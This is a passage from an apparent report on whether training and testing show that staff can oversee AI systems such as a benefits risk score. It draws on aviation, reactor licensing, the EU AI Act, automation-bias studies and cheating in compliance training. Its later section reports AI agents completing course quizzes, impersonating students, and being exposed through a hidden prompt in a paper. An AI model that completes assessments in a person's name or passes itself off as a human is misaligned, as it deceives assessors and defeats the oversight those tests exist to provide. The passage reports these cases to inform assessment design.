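The two-year list includes the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Reactor operators therefore practise responding when automation goes wrong, while many AI courses only describe such failures.

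If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and evidence of it, before the operator returns to licensed duties. Part 53, a newer set of rules written with advanced reactors in mind, is stricter. The employer must take an operator who fails the two-yearly examination off licensed duties until the operator has completed any necessary training and passed a retake.

After passing, operators at power plants must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay on duty. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator before working alone again. Caseworkers who return to using risk scores after a year on another team rarely face a similar requirement.

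The plant's training records contain much more than the names and dates that the benefits office keeps. They must include copies of the written examinations, the operator's answers, the results of the operating tests, and a record of any extra training the operator received to address a weakness, so an inspector can see what the operator got wrong.

Plants mostly test their own operators, which could tempt them to set easy tests. To guard against this, the NRC approves each programme, can ask for copies of the tests and can examine operators itself. NRC (1994) describes an earlier requirement that every operator pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence.

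No clean experiment has tested whether the checks work in either occupation. Better machines, backup systems and the study of past accidents have also made flying and nuclear power safer, and nobody has compared checked pilots with similar unchecked ones on passenger flights. Both occupations do show that regular tests of this kind are feasible, and that a failed test can lead to retraining instead of dismissal.

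### What the AI rules require

The EU AI Act comes close to this view but does not fully adopt it. Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because the Act lists competence and training separately, a deployer that can prove only training still lacks evidence of competence.

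However, the Article doesn't specify how a deployer should establish competence or mention a test. A deployer could argue that a relevant degree or ten years in the job is enough. The researcher Johannes Walter raised a weakness in that argument in an interview with Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Judges have a great deal of legal training, he said, but little research shows what would improve their handling of AI advice.

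Article 14 deals mainly with system design. Providers must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Awareness is a low bar, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid could be wrong and most of them still followed its wrong instructions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, the Article goes further and generally requires two competent, trained and authorised people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

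Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The benefits office, as a public authority, has until 2 August 2030 if its risk score was in use before December 2027 and the design doesn't change significantly. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying Article 26, and these could settle what counts as competence.

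Other official texts vary in how strongly they call for proof of ability. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for organisations to define, assess and document how they ensure that operators are proficient with the system. Velasco and colleagues omit this when they summarise the framework as requiring only that staff receive risk training relevant to their duties. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence each role needs, make sure people have it and keep evidence. But that competence can be based on education, training or experience, so a certificate may satisfy an auditor.

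US federal agencies have firmer instructions. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These practices include both training and assessing the people who operate such systems, but the memorandum sets no common test or pass mark.

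US prosecutors use the Justice Department's September 2024 guidance on corporate compliance programmes to assess companies after something has gone wrong. The guidance covers all compliance training. Under it, prosecutors should ask how the company measured whether its training worked, whether it tested employees on what they had learned, and what it did about those who failed. A company that has only completion records can't answer any of these questions. The guidance doesn't require testing, but it gives companies a reason to test employees before a prosecutor asks.

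### Interface's three tiers

Velasco and colleagues, writing for the think tank Interface in August 2026, proposed three levels of proof, one for each of three tiers of staff. A person's tier depends on what they do with AI, regardless of seniority or technical background.

The lowest tier, L0, covers everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors. They need to know which AI systems it uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. L1 is for people whose jobs require AI, and they should also learn how to check the outputs of their tools.

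L2 is for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness. They must be able to monitor the system, recognise when it malfunctions or its performance drifts, detect bias, and know when to override it. Only this tier requires the documented assessment of competence, which must be reviewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. The yearly interval resembles the schedules for pilots and reactor operators, but the proposal doesn't specify what the assessment should contain or what should happen to someone who fails it.

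Velasco and colleagues would hold off on certificates until researchers have a validated measure, and they cite a 2024 review of AI literacy scales to show that one is still far off. Few of the scales had undergone more than basic validity checks, and nobody had tested any of them across cultures. Yet employers are supposed to assess their L2 staff now, with no approved way of doing it.

### Cost

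Practical tests take more staff and money than written ones, as *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* notes about dental and medical schools. *Visions and reality* found that even the German medical licensing exams it examined relied heavily on simple knowledge questions and had only minor practical parts.

Sorting staff into tiers saves money where few people oversee high-risk systems. It would save the benefits office very little, because every caseworker who acts on the risk score belongs in L2. If 1,000 caseworkers each spent two hours a year on a test, the total would be 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. Writing new files and marking the answers might double that. It is hard to call this expense prohibitive for an office of that size, although writing the files alone would be a burden for a firm with three employees.

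The larger problem may come when people who failed retake the test. In the worked example with invented numbers, 60 caseworkers who could do the job failed, along with 480 who couldn't. Suppose they all take a second test with new files, and nobody has improved. If the second result doesn't depend on the first, 51 of the 60 will pass this time, which is fairer to them. But 96 of the 480 will also pass, and the share of capable caseworkers among everyone who has passed will fall from 74% to 64%.

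Suppose that retraining turns half of the 480 into able reviewers before they retake the test. The share rises to 78%, and 595 able caseworkers pass instead of 391. Retakes therefore help only if the retraining works. If an office just lets people retake the test until they pass, its record of passes will show little more than who completed the course.

### Agreeing on a standard

Critics can fairly ask what a caseworker would have to do to pass. No authority has decided how many wrong scores a competent reviewer should catch, or how many correct ones they may wrongly question. Assessors will also disagree about borderline answers. Aviation has this problem too, and the European regulator EASA has guidance for instructors on assessing and grading pilots consistently.

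Staff can be tested on the particular system they oversee even without a general standard. A reactor operator's licence is valid for one plant, so the operator doesn't have to prove a general ability to run reactors. The benefits office could likewise test whether caseworkers can catch the known faults of its own risk score, including merged earnings records, without waiting for a validated measure of AI literacy. It would have to choose and defend its own pass mark. Other offices couldn't rely on the result, and caseworkers couldn't rely on it when applying for jobs elsewhere.

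A local test can still treat competent people unfairly. *Foreign‐Trained Dentists' Experiences of the Swedish Proficiency Test* reports that older candidates are more likely to fail the simulated part of Sweden's test for dentists who qualified abroad, possibly because experienced dentists work in efficient ways that a standardised marking scheme penalises. The Swedish system tests dentists' knowledge and then their simulated skills, before evaluating them during six months of clinical practice. An office could also look at how a caseworker has handled real files before acting on a poor test result.

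That would require good records of real decisions. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but not what was on the clinician's screen or whether there was still time to intervene. Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, so she has a stake in the problem, but the problem is real. If the benefits office stores only "approved" or "overridden", nobody can later tell a careful approval from a careless one.

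### Cockpits and offices

The last objection is that most caseworkers' mistakes are smaller and easier to reverse than a pilot's, which can kill hundreds of people in a minute. This is a good reason not to test everybody who uses a chatbot, but a weaker reason not to test staff who oversee a risk score that affects every claim, since one undetected fault can take money from thousands of people before anyone appeals.

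Office work is also much easier to simulate. Reproducing a cockpit or a reactor control room takes expensive machinery, but a practice claim can look exactly like a real one on the same screen. *A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* already applies Miller's levels to desk work, adapting them for librarians who help researchers search the literature.

AI systems, though, may change faster than aircraft do. A supplier can update a risk score several times in a year, and a test based on earlier faults may miss the new ones. Annual testing would then be too infrequent, so Velasco and colleagues also ask for a review whenever the system changes.

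The difference that should worry a test designer most is that an AI system's errors may give no warning. Many of the emergencies that pilots rehearse come with an alarm or an obvious change in how the aircraft behaves, whereas the claim that scored 91 looked like any other. Pilots have trouble with silent failures as well. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although the information they needed was available to check. Pilots are tested regularly and still made these errors, so a pass in one kind of emergency doesn't guarantee vigilance in another. A caseworker who finds five wrong scores among 20 practice files has shown that she can recognise them when she is looking, but at work she may see several hundred correct scores before the next wrong one.

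## The case that working conditions matter more than training

People who hold the third view think that oversight usually fails because of the task a person has to do, whereas course certificates and test results describe only the person. If the benefits office doubled its caseload tomorrow, its caseworkers would have half as long to look at each claim, but 98% of them would still have finished the course, and everyone who had passed a test would still hold the pass.

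Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they all assume people can do this. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't. He also thinks the policies do some harm, because an agency that can point to a human reviewer can more easily adopt a faulty system and avoid blame for the results.

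Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification. Under such a rule, the benefits office would have needed evidence about its caseworkers before it bought the risk score.

So Green would test the whole arrangement of people, software and workload. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes an example from Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the standard reading by two people. Among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds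 did not become more common. Sánchez also describes smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. An arrangement can evidently do well overall even if the people in it remain prone to automation bias.

### What the 2010 review concluded about training

Supporters of this view often cite Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation requires. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

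They were just as firm about automation bias, which they said affects both experts and novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They attributed both problems mainly to attention. A busy person checks a system less often when it seems to be working, and usually this does no harm. Telling that person that the system sometimes fails does not give them more attention for checking it.

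If a course halved the number of wrong scores that caseworkers accepted, it would not have "prevented" automation bias, and the review's sentence would still be true. "Simple practice" is also narrower than training in general, since an exercise built around system failures involves more than repetition. The review therefore supports the claim that trained people still show automation bias, but not that they show as much of it as untrained people, although readers sometimes interpret it that way.

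Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in teams, so requiring a second signature may not solve the problem. If both caseworkers see the score of 91 before they open the file, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Why errors get past capable reviewers

Rare errors make checking feel pointless, even to someone who is good at it. Suppose a caseworker flags 80% of wrong scores and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. In a test with five wrong scores among 20 files, she would flag four of the five and perhaps one correct score, so most of her flags would be right. Now suppose that at work only five scores in every 1,000 are wrong. With the same ability, she would again flag four of the five, but she would also flag about 50 correct scores, so more than nine in ten of her flags would be wrong. After a few months of that, many people would stop following up their suspicions,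 and an earlier test result would then be weak evidence of how well they check scores at work.

Caseload makes this worse. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was discussing decisions to ban Gmail accounts, but the same time pressure applies in a benefits office. A caseworker with seven and a half hours to review 30 claims has 15 minutes for each. With 90 claims, she has five minutes for each, and if comparing payslips with recorded earnings takes four minutes, she has one minute left for the rest of the claim.

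Reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at individual cases. Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it performed poorly, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the decline in its reliability. A doctor may notice that one warning doesn't fit the patient in front of her, but she can't tell from single patients that the system has become less reliable across the hospital. Similarly, one caseworker couldn't discover that the risk score merges records for people with common surnames unless somebody collected the cases.

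A lack of authority can have a similar effect. If a caseworker needs a manager's approval to depart from a score, and the manager usually refuses, she has little reason to look for mistakes that she can't correct. Her results on practice files would not show this, because no manager has to approve her decisions on them.

### The effort of checking

The best evidence on effort is an annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen presented a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand to control which ones were wrong. After three opening tables, everyone reviewed seven more, four of which came with a wrong figure.

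Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The others also had to type in the right one. This small extra task led people to object less often, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but about the same as the other group's once Beck and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

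Whether that reluctance does damage depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the caseworker wrongly doubts a correct score, the office loses a few minutes, but if she accepts a wrong one, a claimant may lose a month's income. An office in that position would want to make objecting as easy as accepting, and could ask for the written explanation later.

Two other changes to the conditions made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, though the sum was small and few people could expect to win it. They also varied whether the three opening suggestions were all correct or all wrong. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did, and sceptics caught more errors. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, and the study didn't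 assign attitudes at random, but the finding still counts against the idea that conditions explain everything.

The type of error made the largest difference. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which figures count, although every screen showed a summary of those rules.

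This suggests why fluent AI output is hard to check. A chatbot's letter to a claimant will rarely contain the spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences that alert a reader to a careless human draft. Its mistakes are more likely to be substantive, such as a deadline from the wrong benefit, and a reviewer has to know the rules to notice them. The 31% figure therefore also supports training reviewers, or giving the work to people who already know the subject.

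### Warnings beside the answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a June 2026 trial that changed what reviewers saw while they worked. The reviewers were 72 physicians, all of whom had received training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the researchers had planted a serious error in the recommendation.

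One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard benchmark, and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

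Since both groups had AI training, the training can't explain the difference between them. The result is good evidence that trained people can do better when the screen shows them where to look, but weaker evidence about how much better, because the interval runs from a trivial gain to a large one. The 7.6 points measure the quality of reasoning across the cases, so they don't mean that physicians caught 7.6% more errors. The group received both cues together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

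The three models that produce the traffic light might make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and physicians who have learned to trust it may look even less closely. The benefits office could use a simpler signal that doesn't depend on another model. If the screen showed that the system had matched an earnings record by name alone, the caseworker would know to compare it with the payslips.

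### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to change the task is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The caseworker would read the claim and note whether it looked suspicious before seeing the score of 91. If her judgment and the score disagreed, she would have a reason to look again. If she sees the score first, it may influence how she reads the whole file.

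Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this idea in an online experiment with 199 people, published in 2021. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An office that chose its software based on staff preference might well pick the version that lets the most errors through.

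Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues published a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who interpret animals' X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The study is too small to settle whether deciding first has these effects.

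Under-reliance on AI is a real problem in medicine. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to use a lot of correct advice. Sánchez still favours forming a view before consulting the system and then checking any disagreement. He presents this as a concept and says nobody has shown that it improves patient outcomes.

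Hiding the score also takes time, because the caseworker has to assess every claim properly before seeing it. The office bought the software largely to avoid that work. It could hide the score only for claims where a wrong decision would stop someone's payments, or for a random sample to keep caseworkers in practice.

### Loss of skill through AI use

The World Economic Forum wants tests repeated because people may lose skills when AI does most of the work. The most widely discussed evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious tissue on the screen during the examination.

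Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had begun to use such software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived, 1,443 in all, by 19 doctors. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the study had no control group, and the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

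A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
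|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was still somewhat higher after it was removed, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for changes in the patients and other factors. The experienced doctors' rate fell slightly, well within what chance could produce. The margin of error allows a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Several of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

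The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they counted different things and their doctors differed in how long and how heavily they had used AI. AI may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with the software, though they reviewed the past records of only six doctors. On this evidence, loss of skill is a plausible risk that an employer should watch for but should not assume always happens.

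Spotting a growth unaided is also a different task from noticing that an AI system has missed one, so the studies are relevant to oversight only to the extent that the second skill depends on the first. In the benefits office, checking the score does seem to depend closely on being able to assess claims unaided, since a caseworker who can no longer do so has nothing to compare the score with.

### Experts doing their own work

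Critics of the view that working conditions matter more than training point out that many experiments on automation bias used people with no knowledge of the task and no reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing small tasks quickly. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks in their own field. When experts did show bias on tasks like those they did at work, it was much weaker.

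If that pattern holds, a benefits office should not expect its caseworkers to behave like people recruited online. Caseworkers know the rules, have seen thousands of payslips, and some will have met people who lost money through a mistake. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

A count of 13 studies is weak evidence for this because it gives small and large studies the same weight, and because the experts differed from the online workers in more than their expertise. A small bonus did not improve performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment, though such a bonus is a poor substitute for professional responsibility. The pilots who made errors in the flight-simulator studies were also experts doing their own job, and Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well. These findings are compatible if expertise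 weakens the bias in many settings without removing it.

Staff also need the knowledge to make use of good working conditions. Even if an office halved the caseload, put the payslips next to the score and let every caseworker override it, a new recruit who didn't know which earnings count towards a claim would still approve the wrong amount.

### The difference between "not enough" and "useless"

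The evidence for better conditions is not evidence against training. Everyone in the 2026 physician trial had AI training, so the trial can't show what the training achieved, just as Skitka's experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped. Sánchez cites another trial in which wrong advice misled physicians with AI training, which again shows that training was not enough.

An invented example shows how training and conditions depend on each other. To catch the merged earnings record, a caseworker has to open the payslips and then recognise that they contradict the score. If caseworkers now open the payslips in 30% of such claims and recognise the problem in half of those, they catch 15% of the errors.

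| Change | Open the payslips | Recognise the problem | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Training only | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| More time only | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 81% |

With these numbers, more time achieves more than training, but training helps much more once caseworkers have time, adding 36 percentage points instead of 12. With different starting figures, training could achieve more than time. If caseworkers already opened the payslips in 90% of claims but recognised the problem in only 30% of those, they would catch 27% of the errors. Giving them time to open the payslips in every claim would raise that to 30%, while training that brought recognition to 90% would raise it to 81%.

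If its software logs the documents that caseworkers open, the benefits office can find out which situation it is in by checking whether they opened the payslips for claims that an auditor later found to be wrong. If most had opened them and approved the score anyway, they probably need training on what to look for, or the work needs people who know the rules better. If most had never opened them, the office should look first at the caseload and the screen layout. It should also ask the caseworkers why, because some may not have known that the payslips could contradict the score, which a short briefing could fix.

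## Does finishing a course show that anything was learned?

A briefing will teach caseworkers to compare the payslips with the score only if they attend it and take it in. The same is true of an online course, where the office also can't see who is at the keyboard. The completion record shows only that somebody using a caseworker's login reached the end. An auditor who concludes from it that the caseworker can spot a wrong score has to assume that she did the course herself, that she learned from it, and that any quiz at the end tested something close to the job.

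### Shared answers at accounting firms

The best evidence on whether people do their own courses comes from large accounting firms, where regulators have investigated how staff got through compulsory training. In 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies, fined KPMG's Australian firm US$450,000. The PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Sanctions* (2021) describes a training system that was stricter than many. KPMG's online platform logged when each person opened and finished a course, and it gave no credit for a course with a test until the person had passed the test.

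From at least 2016 until early 2020, more than 1,100 people at KPMG gave or received answers to tests in the firm's training courses. Most of them emailed documents containing the answers. Others used text messages, printed sheets or a shared server, or talked while taking the test in the same room. The courses covered accounting, auditing and professional independence, which means avoiding ties to a client that could bias an audit. KPMG monitored its training only by tracking who had finished the courses and tests. Except in the annual independence course, it hadn't told staff to take the tests without help.

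KPMG disciplined 1,131 people, about 12% of its staff. That percentage doesn't show how many completion records were worthless, since some of those disciplined had supplied answers and may have known the material well, and other people may have cheated without being caught. But for four years, nobody could have told from the records who had learned the rules and who had copied a colleague. A senior employee's record didn't guarantee learning either. Ho (2021), in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*, reports that 46 people lost pay, including 16 partners.

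Similar cases followed at other firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission announced in *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) that EY's US firm had agreed to pay $100 million. The firm admitted that a significant number of its auditors had cheated on the ethics part of the accountancy exam and on courses they needed to keep their licences. Some of those courses taught them to judge whether a client's accounts followed the rules. According to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022), almost 50 employees shared answer keys to the ethics exam and hundreds more cheated on the courses.

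Exam cheating at KPMG in the Netherlands extended to the management board. Ho (2024) reports in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* that more than 500 people were involved between 2017 and 2022. The Dutch firm had known since June 2020 that staff at KPMG's British firm were sharing answers. According to the PCAOB (2024), the US audit regulator, the Dutch firm took "virtually no steps" to find out whether its own staff were doing the same until a whistleblower came forward two years later. The PCAOB fined the firm $25 million. In June 2025 it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million for training misconduct involving hundreds of people at each firm (PCAOB, 2025).

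The fines are a poor measure of how much cheating took place, because they also reflect how each firm dealt with regulators. EY and KPMG Netherlands gave investigators false or misleading information, while KPMG Australia reported itself within 15 days and paid far less. It's hard to say how common such cheating is outside accounting, because few employers have a regulator that examines their training tests this closely. The lack of similar cases elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence that staff there do their own work.

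### A test about AI, answered with AI

Staff can now get test answers from an AI tool instead of a colleague. In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia took a compulsory AI course that included a downloadable reference manual. The test allowed participants to consult the manual, but the partner uploaded it to an AI tool and had the tool answer a question. KPMG's monitoring software detected this in August. The partner was fined A$10,000 and had to retake the test, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*.

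HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, from a magazine for personnel managers, reports that the partner's case was one of 28 the firm had found since its financial year began in July 2025. The other 27 involved managers or more junior staff. KPMG has about 10,000 employees and runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year, so 28 cases is well under 1% of the tests, even though the count was made in February and covers only part of the year. But the count includes only people KPMG caught. Software on the firm's computers would probably have missed anyone who photographed the questions with a private phone.

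The partner's offence is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it first appears. Looking something up in a manual with an AI tool is an ordinary use of AI at work, and a person who does it may understand the tool well. But KPMG couldn't tell from that answer whether the partner could have judged what the tool produced. It could only find out by asking again without the tool, which is roughly what it did.

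KPMG's chief executive, Andrew Yates, told reporters that cheating was very hard to control. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, decided in late 2025 to stop holding remote exams because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating. Employers who end a half-hour course with a ten-question quiz usually have no safeguards.

### AI agents that take the whole course

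An AI agent, a program that operates software to carry out tasks on a person's behalf, can open and take a course test. In autumn 2025 the company Perplexity gave students free access to Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. A developer soon posted a 16-second clip in which he typed "Complete the assignment" and Comet worked through a module on the course site Coursera. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI* that Perplexity's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this." Roytburg took it for a web design assignment. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Perplexity CEO Gives "Don't Do This" Warning*, the developer later said that the course was about AI ethics, responsibility and creativity, and the agent had answered 12 questions from a module meant to take 45 minutes.

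Teachers have also seen AI agents do coursework, which is better evidence than a clip a user posts to show off. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes trying Comet in a free account on Canvas, a widely used learning management system, where it "jumped right into completing quizzes". When another user asked the maker of Canvas to block such agents, the company marked the request "Will not consider". California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relays reports from community college teachers that agents log in with a student's credentials, read the materials and hand in work that mostly looks human. The agents identify themselves as ordinary browsers, so the learning system has little information it can use to detect them.

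AI can also pass as a student in longer courses. In *The Case of an AI Agent*, Marcello (2026) reports discovering, through a hidden prompt in the final paper, that an agent had impersonated a student in an undergraduate course on media and information literacy. In an earlier experiment, researchers secretly enrolled ChatGPT in an online master's course in health administration. It earned high marks for nearly a whole semester, and according to Newton, nobody noticed.

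None of this shows how many employees use an agent to do their compliance training, but it does suggest who would be tempted. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) puts the risk highest in required courses where the stakes are high and interest is low. A compulsory AI course can easily fit that description. The personnel software company Remote told its roughly 2,000 employees that anyone who skipped a five-hour AI course would get a poor performance review, and its chief executive said that everyone eventually finished. Sukheja's *'AI will run the world'* reports that Remote gave them five paid hours for the course. That removes one reason to cheat, but when skipping a course leads to a poor review, a 100% completion rate is mainly evidence that employees wanted to avoid the penalty.

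Cheating can undermine a good test as well as a bad quiz. In the worked example with invented numbers, caseworkers reviewed practice files, and 74% of those who passed could do the job. Suppose the office lets them take that test at home, and 30% of those who can do the job and 30% of those who can't use an AI agent that always passes. Then 358 of the 400 caseworkers who can do the job pass, and so do 264 of the 600 who can't. The share of those passing who can do the job falls to 58%. It falls further if those who can't do the job are more likely to use the agent, as they may well be.

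### Passing without learning

Even if the caseworker did the course herself and passed, she may have already known the material. If the office gave the quiz only at the end, an average mark of 80% could mean that staff learned a great deal or that they would have scored 78% before the course. Giving a similar quiz at the start takes a few minutes and would show, at least roughly, how much they learned.

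A caseworker may pass a course without knowing much of the material. Suppose the final quiz has ten questions with four options each, the pass mark is eight, and she knows five of the answers. If she can rule out two obviously wrong options on each of the other five questions and guesses between the remaining two, she has a 50% chance of passing. With three attempts and fresh questions each time, her chance of passing at least once is 87.5%, even if she learns nothing between attempts. Quizzes that repeat the same questions and reveal the right answers are easier still.

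On average, people do learn from workplace training. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many evaluations in 2003 and found that training raised scores on measures of learning by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which means the average trainee does better than about 73% of people without the training. However, an organisation that evaluates a course has probably taken some care over it, so the average may overstate how much people learn from the slides that many offices buy.

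Feedback forms are the most common tool for judging who learned from a course, but trainees' opinions of a course are only weakly related to what they learned. A 1997 meta-analysis by George Alliger and colleagues pooled 34 studies that had measured training in more than one way. How much trainees enjoyed a course had a correlation of only 0.02 with their knowledge at the end and 0.07 with their later use of the training at work. Their ratings of how useful the course was had higher correlations, 0.26 with knowledge and 0.18 with use at work.

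A knowledge test straight after the course predicted use at work less well than those opinions of usefulness did. The test's correlation with use at work was 0.11, while the correlation for demonstrations of skill at the end of the training was 0.18. So if the benefits office had room for only one question on its form, "Will this help you deal with risk scores?" would be a better choice than "Did you enjoy the course?", although neither answer would reveal much about a particular caseworker.

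These correlations compare trainees with one another, so they don't show whether the training worked. Even if every caseworker improved by the same amount, quiz scores might not predict who checks payslips most carefully. Workload and managers also affect what people do after a course, which weakens the link between any test and their later work. The correlations are still a reason not to treat a high quiz score as a prediction of careful work.

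Offices often skip the quiz and ask staff how much they think they learned. A 2010 meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann and colleagues, covering education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were only moderately related to what they had learned. The ratings were more closely related to how motivated people felt and how satisfied they were with the course. When people practised rating themselves and got feedback on their ratings, the relation to learning grew stronger but was still weaker than the relation to motivation. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies they looked at had treated such ratings as evidence of learning.

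### Measuring AI literacy

Much of the research on AI literacy has the same weakness, because it relies on people's ratings of their own ability. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I can tell when an AI system is likely to be wrong". In a performance test, they answer questions that have right and wrong answers. Tomáš Lintner's 2024 review, which Velasco and colleagues cite, covered 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and three tested performance.

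Most of the 16 scales were internally consistent, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with related ones. A scale can pass this test even if people rate themselves inaccurately, because a person who overrates herself on one statement will probably do so on the next. Researchers had rarely checked whether a scale could detect change over time, which an employer would need in order to compare scores before and after a course. Nobody had worked out the measurement error of any of the scales, so an office whose average rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 would struggle to tell whether the rise reflected a real change.

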